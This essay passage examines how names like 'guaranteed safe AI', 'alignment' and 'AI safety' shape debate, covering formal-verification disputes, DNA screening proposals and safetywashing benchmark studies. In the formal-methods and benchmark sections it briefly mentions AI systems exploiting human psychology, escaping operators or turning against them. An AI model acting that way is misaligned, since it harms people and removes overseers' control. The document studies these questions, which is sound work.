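Ammann largely agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that large networks are too big to verify, but replied that nobody working on the agenda was trying to verify them. The name makes this misunderstanding likely, because "guaranteed safe AI" seems to mean that the guarantee is about the AI itself. Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter about the agenda, came close to saying that the agenda "isn't about AI at all". On that view, the agenda is about making software secure when the programmers happen to be extremely powerful AIs.

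The last objection in the table comes from Hatfield-Dodds's comment on Ammann's reply. Hatfield-Dodds conceded that the two arguments often come from different advocates, but both appear in Ammann's reply. Ammann wrote that the approach suits well-understood areas such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Yet Ammann also presented the approach as an answer to AI systems that could exploit human psychology or escape their operators. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a specification against exploiting psychology.

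Ammann defends the agenda by arguing that many narrow applications, all built by the same method, could together provide broad coverage. Securing critical software alone would make it harder for a hostile AI to cause havoc. This is a reasonable case for funding the work, but it describes a collection of secured systems, which isn't what most people would picture from the name.

A commenter who had worked on provable security in cryptography had a similar complaint about the Goldhaber and Omohundro post. The post opened with the prospect of superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029, but when pressed, Omohundro talked about proving that voting methods and prediction markets work as designed. The commenter could not see how such a modest goal was an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro replied that it was only the first stage. Two critics noticed the same gap in different texts, so it is unlikely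 to be one reader's misunderstanding.

### Three versions of a "provably safe" DNA machine

The argument about DNA shows most clearly how a phrase can set the standard critics hold a proposal to. Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro were asking for DNA machines that verify that each sequence is safe for humans, and said this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that they "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. The machine would only check that a sequence was on a list approved by, for example, a biosafety board, and the proof would show that nobody could make it skip the check.

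Ammann defended a third version, in which the machine would compare every protein that a virus's genes produce with every protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This is sound over-approximation, meaning that a model's estimate of the danger may be too high but never too low. Ammann accepts that the check would also block some useful gene therapies.

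| Version | What has to be worked out | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Whether the risk of a harmful use is below a set limit | Whether the model linking molecules to disease is right |
| Ammann | Whether a virus could enter human cells | Harm by other routes, such as gene editing |
| Omohundro | Whether the sequence is on an approved list | Whether everything on the list is safe |

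The term "provably safe DNA synthesis" could describe all three, but they differ enormously in difficulty. The approved list needs no new biology, while the first version may need a great deal.

The demanding version that Hatfield-Dodds criticized came from Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote that AI for biochemical design would make nothing unless it was "provably safe for humans". In the same paper, they also described a more modest goal of machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds responded to the broad claim and Omohundro defended the narrow one, so they were mostly arguing about different things. A title such as "tamper-proof screening against an approved list" would probably have prevented this exchange, but it would not have answered the objection to the version by Dalrymple and colleagues, which does depend on predicting disease.

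### The standard that advocates set for themselves

Tegmark and Omohundro called their approach "the only hope for a guaranteed solution" to the AI control problem. Phrases like this clearly affected how Dickson judged the agenda. When Martinez Suñe objected to the 0% figure, Dickson quoted this passage and pointed out that the word "probability" hardly appears in Tegmark and Omohundro's paper until near the end. Dickson therefore based the 0% standard on the paper's text rather than the agenda's name.

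There is also some evidence that a weaker claim would have drawn milder criticism. Dickson, a critic, wrote that the claims "would be much more reasonable" if researchers wanted only very rough estimates of failure rates. Dougherty, who supports the agenda, thought the 2023 paper sounded too much like a plan to write good values into a specification and prove the software correct. Both took the text to promise more than most people working on the agenda now defend.

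But Dickson also had a reason for a strict standard that didn't depend on what the advocates had written. A single dangerous order could be catastrophic, and attackers would keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. With a limit of one in a million per attempt, that chance would be about one in 10,000. The threat is therefore a reason to require a very low failure rate, but not a rate of zero.

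The difference between limiting risk and eliminating it affects whether the agenda is possible at all. An engineer can hope to prove a risk limit of one in a million under stated assumptions, but a promise of zero risk fails as soon as anyone finds a doubtful assumption. The phrases "provably safe" and "guaranteed safe" pushed the debate towards zero risk, a standard that no physical system can meet.

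The names also affected how Dickson read the later paper. One commenter thought that Dickson's essay criticized Tegmark and Omohundro fairly reasonably, if uncharitably, but then treated the plan of Dalrymple and colleagues as essentially the same. This was an easy assumption to make, because Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the later paper and "guaranteed safe" sounds at least as strong as "provably safe".

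### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro thinks critics have the argument backwards. His claim is that a complex system without a proof is "very likely to be unsafe", not that a proof makes safety easy. Testing can find flaws but can't show that none remain, and a powerful AI will look for the ones testers missed. On this view, ordinary software survives without proofs only because skilled attackers have been rare.

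This argument doesn't depend on the agenda's name, and it becomes stronger as AI systems get better at finding flaws. But it shows at most that a proof is necessary, while the word "guaranteed" suggests that a proof is enough.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists four other conditions that must hold for a safety proof to show that a deployed system is safe. The verifier must accept only genuine proofs, the theory behind it must not prove false statements, the mathematical definition of safety must capture what people mean, and the description of the system must match the deployed system. Most of the critics' objections concern the last two conditions.

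The title refers to the logical form of the claims. "This program is safe" means that nothing bad happens at any step, however long the program runs. One bad step refutes the claim, but no amount of running the program can confirm it. "This program has a safety proof" means that a certain finite text exists, and anyone who finds it can check it. A proof is valuable because this finite check replaces an endless search for a bad step.

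Omohundro also claimed that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property a system has must have a proof. This goes too far, because the theorem covers statements that hold in every structure satisfying the axioms, while a program only has to be safe in the actual world. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements of the "nothing bad ever happens" kind have no proof in a given theory. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every case of acceptable behaviour once cases become complex enough.

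These results are not much of a problem for the practical plan. Omohundro had already answered a similar point by saying that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. The verifier would reject some safe designs, which would take extra time and money but do no harm.

Omohundro argued that an AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows every rule in the engineers' handbooks. One commenter replied that those rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not withstand a powerful adversary and said that people would need better ones. Faster proofs don't solve the problem of specifying those rules.

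### A bet about a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed several projects, including a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would make one, and Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified design, with a proof that mechanical picking can't open the lock, and made at least three physical copies. If such a lock exists by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it.

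At these odds, Hatfield-Dodds would have to be more than 91% confident of winning to expect a profit, while Goldhaber would only need to think the project had more than about a 9% chance of success. An advocate of the agenda could therefore take the bet even if they thought they would probably lose. Despite the agenda's name, Goldhaber can believe the research is worth doing without believing that a guarantee will arrive on schedule.

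The bet also avoids most of the problems with wording, because it specifies a product, a deadline and a test. But a third person still asked what would count as picking the lock, and whether a purpose-built device would qualify. A fourth answered that defining "pick" well is a large part of the difficulty of the proof itself, and suggested leaving disputes to an arbiter.

### One layer among several

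A commenter who called "guaranteed safe AI" a misnomer was thinking of the Swiss cheese model, which safety engineers often use to describe their defences. In this model, every layer of defence has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up. Ammann had written that the approach was no cure-all, and the commenter thought that anything short of a cure-all must be one of these imperfect layers.

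Another commenter replied that this confuses the approach with the collection of approaches it belongs to. The commenter interprets Ammann as saying that guaranteed safe AI is not itself a stack of imperfect layers, but that society should use it alongside other methods that are.

Dougherty (2025), in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, comes close to reconciling the two. A single module may be "in some sense cheddar", with no gap between the program and its specification, but the whole defence is still Swiss cheese, because a proof can't close the gap between the specification and the world. The timing attacks on TLS exploited such a gap. If Dougherty is right, "guaranteed", like "verified", suits a component but is misleading for the whole system.

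Not all advocates accept this picture. Dougherty reports that Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between specification and world than fully embrace layered defence. Advocates can therefore use the same name but disagree about whether it is meant literally. A critic who attacks the literal version may be attacking a view that some advocates hold, even if most would disown it.

### A denial from the authors of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

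Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but on their website they answer "No" to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" They doubt that a proof of safety is possible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the real world works, and they think it probably wouldn't be worth it anyway.

Critics cite the "rowhammer" attack on computer memory. According to the circuit diagram, a program that changes cells 1 and 3 can't affect cell 2 between them. But in a real chip, changing the outer cells very rapidly can disturb the middle one and alter its contents. Omohundro uses the same attack to argue for wider use of formal methods, by modelling the chip's electrical behaviour and proving that software never triggers the fault. Both sides agree about what happened to the chip, but disagree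 about whether people can keep extending their models faster than an AI can find what the models leave out.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the standard that "provably safe" implies. They accept justified risks, and compare AI to a car heading for a cliff rather than a car with faulty seatbelts. Someone who demands proof can sound worried about only a small remaining danger, which is the opposite of their message. A name that overstates what a method can achieve may therefore also make the people who use it seem less worried than they are.

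### Who took part in these arguments

Most of these reactions come from people who had read the papers closely. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, had declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper. Forum threads are good evidence of which objections exist, and sometimes of which words prompted them, because critics quote the passages that annoyed them. The threads also record how advocates explain their claims when challenged.

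The threads provide very little evidence of how common any reaction is, because people who liked the name or didn't notice it had little reason to comment. Few participants wrote as funders, and none were obviously officials or companies that sell DNA machines. The threads also leave out people who were put off by the name and never read the papers. These people are the most likely to judge an agenda by its title, so the threads probably underrepresent the simplest misunderstandings.

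They do show that close reading does not fully solve the problem. Dickson had read both papers and knew that the second discusses probabilities, but still thought that its interesting results would need certainty or near-certainty.

### More cautious names

Some researchers have moved to other names. Dougherty's newsletter was still called *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) in autumn 2025, but the November–December issue appeared as *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Dougherty explained that "guarantee" doesn't evoke Swiss cheese, that the old position paper was "very scifi", and that the newsletter would focus on links between AI security and formal methods.

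The new title is very cautious because it is a question and contains no promise. Dougherty also said that the scope would stay largely the same, so this was unusually close to a change of name alone. Nobody seems to have compared readers' expectations before and after the change. Any growth in readership would be hard to attribute to the new title, because Dougherty received a grant for communications work at about the same time.

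Others have kept the older names. In April 2025, Miyazono reported in *Atlas Computing updates* on a "Guaranteed Safe AI Summit" of about 40 people from research, industry and philanthropy. That November, Tegmark still used the term "provably safe AI", now for work that includes a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an undated overview of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 100 people work on it full time.

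The most openly hedged alternative is "probably approximately aligned". It imitates "probably approximately correct", a standard term in the theory of machine learning for a result of this form:

Pr[error ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

In "probably approximately correct", "approximately" refers to ε, the largest error the researcher will tolerate, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance that the error exceeds ε. Both can be as small as the proof allows. As with differential privacy, a very tight bound and a very loose one would have the same name. The phrase describes a precise guarantee to a specialist, but it may sound to a minister like an admission that the system doesn't quite work.

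| Name | What a newcomer learns from it | What a newcomer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | The developers are very confident | Under which conditions, and against which harms? |
| Probably approximately aligned AI | Some doubt and some error remain | How much of each? |
| Asymptotic guarantees | The assurance comes closer to a limit as something increases | How close is it today? |
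| AI security via formal methods | The goal and the method | How much security does the method provide? |
| Secure program synthesis | The product is software | Secure against which attacks? |

Names that describe a method or a product avoid both problems, since they sound neither absolute nor apologetic. "Secure program synthesis" means using AI to write software together with evidence, often a proof, that it is secure. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2026) reported a surge of blog posts about secure program synthesis early that year. The approach covers less than the 2024 paper did, leaving out physical machines and biology, so its name is more cautious partly because its goal is more modest.

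"AI verification" would have been another candidate, but it now has a second meaning. *Apr-May 2026 AI Security via Formal Methods* (2026) points out that people in an emerging field with that name mostly don't use it to mean formal verification. Dougherty had earlier noted a similar use of "verification" for checking that countries comply with a treaty on AI chips.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents formal methods as "scalable oversight", a term for ways of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check in full. A formal system checks the long proof, while a person reads the short statement at the end and decides whether it was the right thing to prove. This label has the advantage of showing that people still have a role, whereas "guaranteed safe" gives no hint that anyone has to judge the specification.

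By late 2026 much of the new work was also narrower than the proposals of 2023 and 2024. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to prove that a fast program for running language models computes the same function as a simple mathematical description of the model. The proof would not show that the model's answers are true or harmless. Because Keystone claims less than the earlier proposals, it avoids most of the objections from Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson, who had both said they supported verified software of this general kind.

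Opponents also use absolute titles, such as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026). A text can also claim more than its cautious name suggests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field of AI security, ranks "formal verification of security properties" ninth in importance. That heading limits the claim to stated properties, but the first sentence beneath it describes guarantees that AI systems and their infrastructure "behave exactly as intended". The heading is more accurate, because a system can meet its specification without doing what people intended.

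## Disputes over the names "alignment" and "AI safety"

Critics of the names "alignment" and "AI safety" usually complain that each has several meanings, so people who think they agree may be talking about different problems. Both names imply much less assurance than "guaranteed safe AI", and critics rarely object that either implies certainty.

### From "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on "Friendly AI". By 2014 the field was gaining recognition, and both MIRI and Stuart Russell wanted a new name for it. Neither liked "the control problem", the term used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One objection was that it sounds adversarial, as if an AI system were already heading the wrong way and its builders had to fight it.

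MIRI's Rob Bensinger recalls in *When was the term AI alignment coined* that Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI that year. Russell's phrase was "value alignment", but MIRI dropped "value" because it didn't want people to think that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem. It gradually became clear that Russell and MIRI had meant somewhat different things by "Friendly AI", and that both had carried their own meanings over to the new name.

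David Dalrymple, who later led the paper on guaranteed safe AI, traced the spread of the term "AI alignment" in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. Paul Christiano, an influential researcher, used the term in 2016 but preferred "AI control" for the problem of stopping AI systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing. Within two years he had renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment*. A newsletter and an online forum adopted the name in 2018, and Wikipedia's editors followed in April 2020.

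Most AI researchers still ignored the problem or doubted that it was real. The language model GPT-3 changed that, according to the AI researcher David Krueger in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French, but it didn't follow instructions, so a user had to type a list of other fruits with their translations and let the model continue the pattern. Alignment techniques turned such models into products that could respond to a direct request.

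Mainstream researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what people want. Krueger points out that the word originally meant getting an AI to *want* to do what people want. A model that wants to do what people want can still fail because it doesn't know how to do the task, which would be an alignment failure only in the newer sense.

### A broader name to win legitimacy

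Krueger dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and sees it as an attempt to make work on human extinction respectable. The broader name also covered familiar problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper about unintended and harmful behaviour in badly designed AI systems.

The plan partly worked, but it also made the name "AI safety" less specific. Krueger was a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute. The other research director, Yarin Gal, was happy to be an "AI safety" researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. People worried about extinction had popularised "AI existential safety" because "AI safety" had become so broad.

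The connotations of the two names have also switched. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had become the more popular term and was more specific to extinction. More recently, a researcher told Krueger that they only did alignment, not "that crazy safety stuff".

Krueger's account is valuable because it comes from a participant, but the motive it gives is Krueger's interpretation. The people who adopted the broad name may also have believed that small and large accidents have similar causes. Gal's choice of words is better evidence, since it shows that a senior researcher could accept the term "AI safety" without the concern it originally referred to.

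The breadth of "AI safety" also made the term easier to attack. Early safety work on language models included racial and gender bias. Krueger says the Trump administration and technology interests used this to dismiss "AI safety" as "woke", and with it widely shared worries about unemployment and extinction. Some researchers and institutions switched to "AI security" in response. Krueger still thinks the term "AI safety" has done fairly little harm and that "alignment" is much worse.

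### Three readings of "alignment"

Suppose a company that makes synthetic DNA tells an AI system to fill every legal order as quickly as possible. A customer places a legal order for a sequence that could help someone make a pathogen, and the system fills it within minutes.

| Reading of "aligned" | Is this system aligned? |
|---|---|
| It does what its developer or user intends | Yes, because it filled a legal order quickly |
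| It has good values | No, because it gave no weight to the danger |
| It produces good outcomes | No, if the customer goes on to make the pathogen |

Good values would not ensure a good outcome. A system that cared about public health could still approve a sequence whose danger nobody had discovered. A system can also be misaligned without doing harm, as when an image generator draws a hand with six fingers.

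The essay *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, whose author ran the Twitter polls on the word's meaning, argues that people take "aligned" as a more sophisticated way to say "good". If so, the DNA company could mislead the public by calling its system aligned, even if the claim were true in the narrow sense.

Krueger adds that a claim of alignment often obscures what evidence supports it. When a company says its model is aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the company's own staff. No model is perfectly aligned, so the useful question is how much alignment is enough, and Krueger says nobody knows. Even perfect alignment could end badly if the AI served an institution that pursued only profit.

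Krueger thinks all these ambiguities make the situation seem better than it is. This is true of the ones on Krueger's list, but a broad meaning can also make the situation seem worse. Someone who counts every six-fingered hand in an AI-generated image as misalignment will find many cases, most of them harmless.

### Proposals to rename the field

The essay on overloading proposes two words to replace "alignment". "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its owner intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. It compares the present situation to grouping engine designers and the makers of navigation systems in one field called "Gud Car Studies". MIRI's older vocabulary similarly distinguished technical failures of Friendly AI from "Friendliness content", but "alignment" covers both.

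The author argues that, because of the missing word, researchers who want to work on "alignment" choose aimability, where they can quickly improve a measurement and publish a paper, and nobody notices that goalcraft has been left out. But aimability would probably attract more researchers under any name, because its results are easier to measure. The proposal also assumes that the two problems are separate, which may be wrong if some goals are much harder than others to train into a system.

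*Don't Call It AI Alignment* proposes keeping "AI safety" as the name of the field and calling the technical problem "AI control". It argues that people disagree too much about ethics for anyone to align an AI with human values, and that general-purpose systems like ChatGPT have no single intended task. It says that people need to keep control of their future. In the author's informal poll, about 70% of respondents did not want an AI aligned solely with utilitarianism, although the author guessed that most of them came from circles where that theory is popular.

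One reply was that "safe" could be just as misleading. An AI guaranteed never to conquer humanity might still kill thousands of people a year, and the public would rightly be angry if its makers, thinking only of extinction, had called it safe.

Bensinger and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, object to "safety" as the name of the goal. They want AI to make the long-run future go extremely well, and a harmless but useless AI would not achieve this. They also worry that the word attracts people who would refuse any risk, however large the benefit.

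Their own technical standard for a "safe" AGI is very low. Following Yudkowsky, they would call a system safe if deploying it had no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. They reason that getting the risk down from near-certainty is the hard part, and that anyone who managed it with a powerful AGI could probably reduce the risk much further. That may be right, but almost nobody outside their circle would call such a system safe. It also wouldn't meet the product-standards definition, since no society would tolerate such a risk.

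Another proposal was to replace "AI risk" with "AI accidents". "Risk" makes many people think of malicious robots from science fiction, whereas "accident" implies that nobody meant any harm. The term also places very different events on one scale of severity, from a self-driving car crash, to a household robot that cooks the cat for dinner, to a superintelligence with a badly designed goal. Sceptics and people worried about AI could then agree that accidents are bad and disagree only about how large they might get. Officials could also raise the subject without having to bring up extinction.

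Critics replied that the word would confuse funders and students. One thought that about 90% of robotics could count as "AI accident prevention", because robots are always bumping into things. If governments began to fund AI safety, computer science departments could relabel their existing work to qualify, as chemists had done with nanotechnology. The proposer answered that this was unlikely, and that money was more likely to reach AGI research if all the work shared one category.

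Another objection is that "accident" means a departure from normal operation, while the main fear about advanced AI is that a system will do exactly what its specification requires, with terrible results. The *BMJ* had banned the word partly because it makes harm sound unavoidable, and applied to AI, it could make the problem sound like a series of bugs. One commenter suggested surveying AI researchers about the two terms, and another warned that respondents might support preventing "accidents" because they were picturing car crashes.

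Few of these proposals have tried to sound alarming, but "AI notkilleveryoneism" does. The name is deliberately clumsy and too specific to include self-driving cars. A critic argued that journalists would take the field much less seriously if they saw the term. This is the trade-off Krueger describes from 2015, between a name that excludes other subjects and one that sounds respectable.

### Whose safety is meant

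Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, have a different complaint about breadth. "AI safety" sounds as if it covers everybody, but many people who use the term are thinking only of extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that this usage implies that a biased police system is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

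They also criticise "misalignment" as a euphemism. If a biased automated system costs someone a job or a loan, calling the decision "misaligned" makes an injustice sound like a technical fault. The word implies that two well-defined things need to be brought into line, which obscures the question of whose preferences count when people disagree. "Ethics" is no more accurate as a name for the other camp, because protecting future generations is also an ethical aim.

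In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Only 609 papers used words from both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group.

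This is good evidence that people who use different vocabularies seldom write papers together, but not that the names keep them apart, since the two groups also have different training and priorities. Because the researchers identified the camps by keywords, they would also have put two teams that studied the same problem in different words in different camps.

### Safety engineers on models and intentions

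Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objects to calling any model "safe". In *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Dobbe calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron (frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems). Dobbe argues that software becomes dangerous when it is too complex for anyone to say what it should and shouldn't do, and that harm arises when a model interacts with people and other systems. Making the model's output more reliable therefore doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

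Dobbe also opposes certifying these models. In 2008 the Peanut Corporation of America sold contaminated peanuts despite a certification system, because its chief executive had ordered staff to repeat failed salmonella tests until one came back negative. Nine people died. The case shows how certification can hide a danger, but it is as much an argument for honest, independent testing as it is against certification.

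In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf explains why a system that does what its developer intended may still be unsafe. Engineers distinguish a system requirement, which states what people want a machine to do, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm it may cause while doing it. In Khlaaf's example, the system requirement for a self-driving car is that it moves into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

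Khlaaf classifies alignment as a kind of system requirement, because it concerns what people want, and distinguishes it from safety. A car that cuts in front of a cyclist to reach the correct lane meets a system requirement but breaks a safety requirement. Khlaaf argues that AI developers have been able to "abdicate safety" by treating alignment and safety as the same.

An alignment researcher could answer that people also want cyclists to stay alive, so a car that really followed their wishes would not cut in. Khlaaf replies that even well-intentioned specifications have unforeseen harmful effects, so engineers still have to look for hazards separately. De Millo and colleagues similarly argued that a proof about a program is useful only if the specification has an independent origin. Khlaaf's distinction therefore applies more clearly to alignment defined as following intent than to alignment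 defined as producing good outcomes.

### The stated and the working meaning of "AI safety"

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which research should count as AI safety. They distinguish a "manifest" concept, the one people believe they are using, from an "operative" concept, the one that determines how they apply a word.

In their account, the manifest concept of AI safety is broad and covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Most official definitions are similar, but in practice many researchers and organisations treat the field as mainly about future catastrophes. Wikipedia's article opens with the broad definition but adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to the survival or power of the human species. In a second narrow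 usage, AI safety is a branch of engineering, which leaves out philosophy and much of policy.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to use the broad meaning in practice as well. They argue that the same research often serves both purposes, since a language model's hate speech and its bomb-making instructions both come from its training data. They also think that a narrow meaning keeps useful experts out of political discussions. They write that under the broad meaning, AI companies would not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

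They consider the objection that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They answer that work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still get money and attention if it reduced more harm than the alternatives. This assumes that a broad field would judge projects on their merits, which real funders may not do. Krueger's experience also suggests that a broad name can attract people who never consider the catastrophic cases. The evidence for the working meaning is also limited, because it consists of quotations and self-descriptions. Gal's use of the term shows that at least some prominent researchers already work with a broad meaning.

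### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Melanie Mitchell had complained that researchers name tests after broad abilities the tests don't measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare how safe their models are, had a similar problem. They define safetywashing as presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety.

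They began with each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They put these in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled the columns so that each had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard method, principal component analysis, then found the set of weights, PC₁, that best separates the models. The capability score of model i is the weighted sum of its results:

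capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This number captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. The team calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after adjusting the benchmarks so that a higher result always meant "safer". A correlation of 100% means that the benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capability score, and −100% means that it ranks them in reverse.

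| Benchmark | Presented as a measure of | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Machine ethics | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Bias | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to misuse | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
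| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks tracked general capability at least as closely as capability benchmarks track each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem.

Their analysis of calibration shows how it can arise. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another does the same at 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, a common measure where lower is better, are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The first model scores better only because it is more accurate. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy,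 whereas a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

The paper suggests three reasons for safetywashing. People tend to treat anything from a safety team as safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want to appeal to grantmakers. The paper does not measure how often any of these happens, but it gives one example of a developer ignoring a benchmark's stated purpose. BBQ, a bias test, includes a set of unambiguous questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous set as a safety measure.

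A benchmark can correlate strongly with general capability and still be relevant to safety. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicines may well prevent harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count work towards such a model as AI safety. Ren and colleagues would reply that ordinary progress will deliver this improvement anyway, so safety researchers should work on something else. They want to reserve "AI safety" for goals that are measurably separate from general capability. Their verdict on "alignment" also rests on two tests of which answers people or AI judges prefer, and these tests provide little evidence about whether a powerful AI would turn against its operators.

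The negative correlations count against Dobbe's claim that the inherent risks of these models have nothing to do with capability, because more capable models knew more that could help someone build a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly notes that GPT-5 may be judged less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help design a weapon.

### Later tests of safety benchmarks

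The 2024 study used models that are now old, but newer work supports much of what it found. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results held for models released before and after October 2024.

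They also found that benchmarks with the same subject often disagreed. Two tests of "bias" could rank the models quite differently, and accuracy on BBQ was closer to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Whether an AI model had graded the answers was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than the subject in their names. The team warns that disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several different things.

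Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar disagreement among benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score of 18 models on the AgentHarm benchmark. On another, R-Judge, it was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour, getting only 4% of those cases right. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model can look safe because it refuses the task or because it is unable to finish it.

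R-Judge has a problem of its own. It asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If p is the proportion of unsafe records, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 ≈ 0.69

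That beat five of the 21 real models, though the program can't distinguish safe records from unsafe ones at all. The link with capability also depended on the measure. It was strong for a score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records (a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge) but weak for the ability to recognise safe ones (0.16).

These studies show that the name "safety score" gives a buyer very little information about what the score measures. None of them tested readers, so they can't show how many people the name misleads.

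### Holding a coalition together

Defenders of broad names argue that every field needs them. "Ethics" covers both rules for allocating donated organs and debates about whether moral claims can be true, yet hearing that someone studies ethics is still informative. A vague name also lets people cooperate without first settling their disagreements. Krueger's account offers some support, since the broad name "AI safety" brought in researchers who would not have joined a field about extinction. Rip and Voß would expect this advantage from an umbrella term.

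But the coalition is weaker than the shared name suggests. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but Bristow and colleagues report that it drew strong criticism from ethics researchers, who thought it gave too much attention to speculative dangers. Both groups wanted to reduce harm from AI, but they did not agree on a position, and Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest that they seldom work together.

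The charge that vague names hide disagreement is better supported, at least for "alignment". Many mainstream researchers count it as progress on alignment when a model carries out its tasks more reliably. People who fear an AI takeover often dismiss the same work as capability research under a safety label. The two groups disagree about whether more reliable models make a takeover less likely, but both can use the word "alignment" without addressing that question.

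How much harm a vague name does also depends on where it appears. People at an "AI safety" conference can ask one another what they work on, so a broad title does little harm and may start useful conversations. A customer comparing two models by their "safety scores" has nobody to ask what the scores measure. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing every such score with a statement of what it measures, how the testers calculated it and which models they compared.

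## Reactions to names chosen by AI companies

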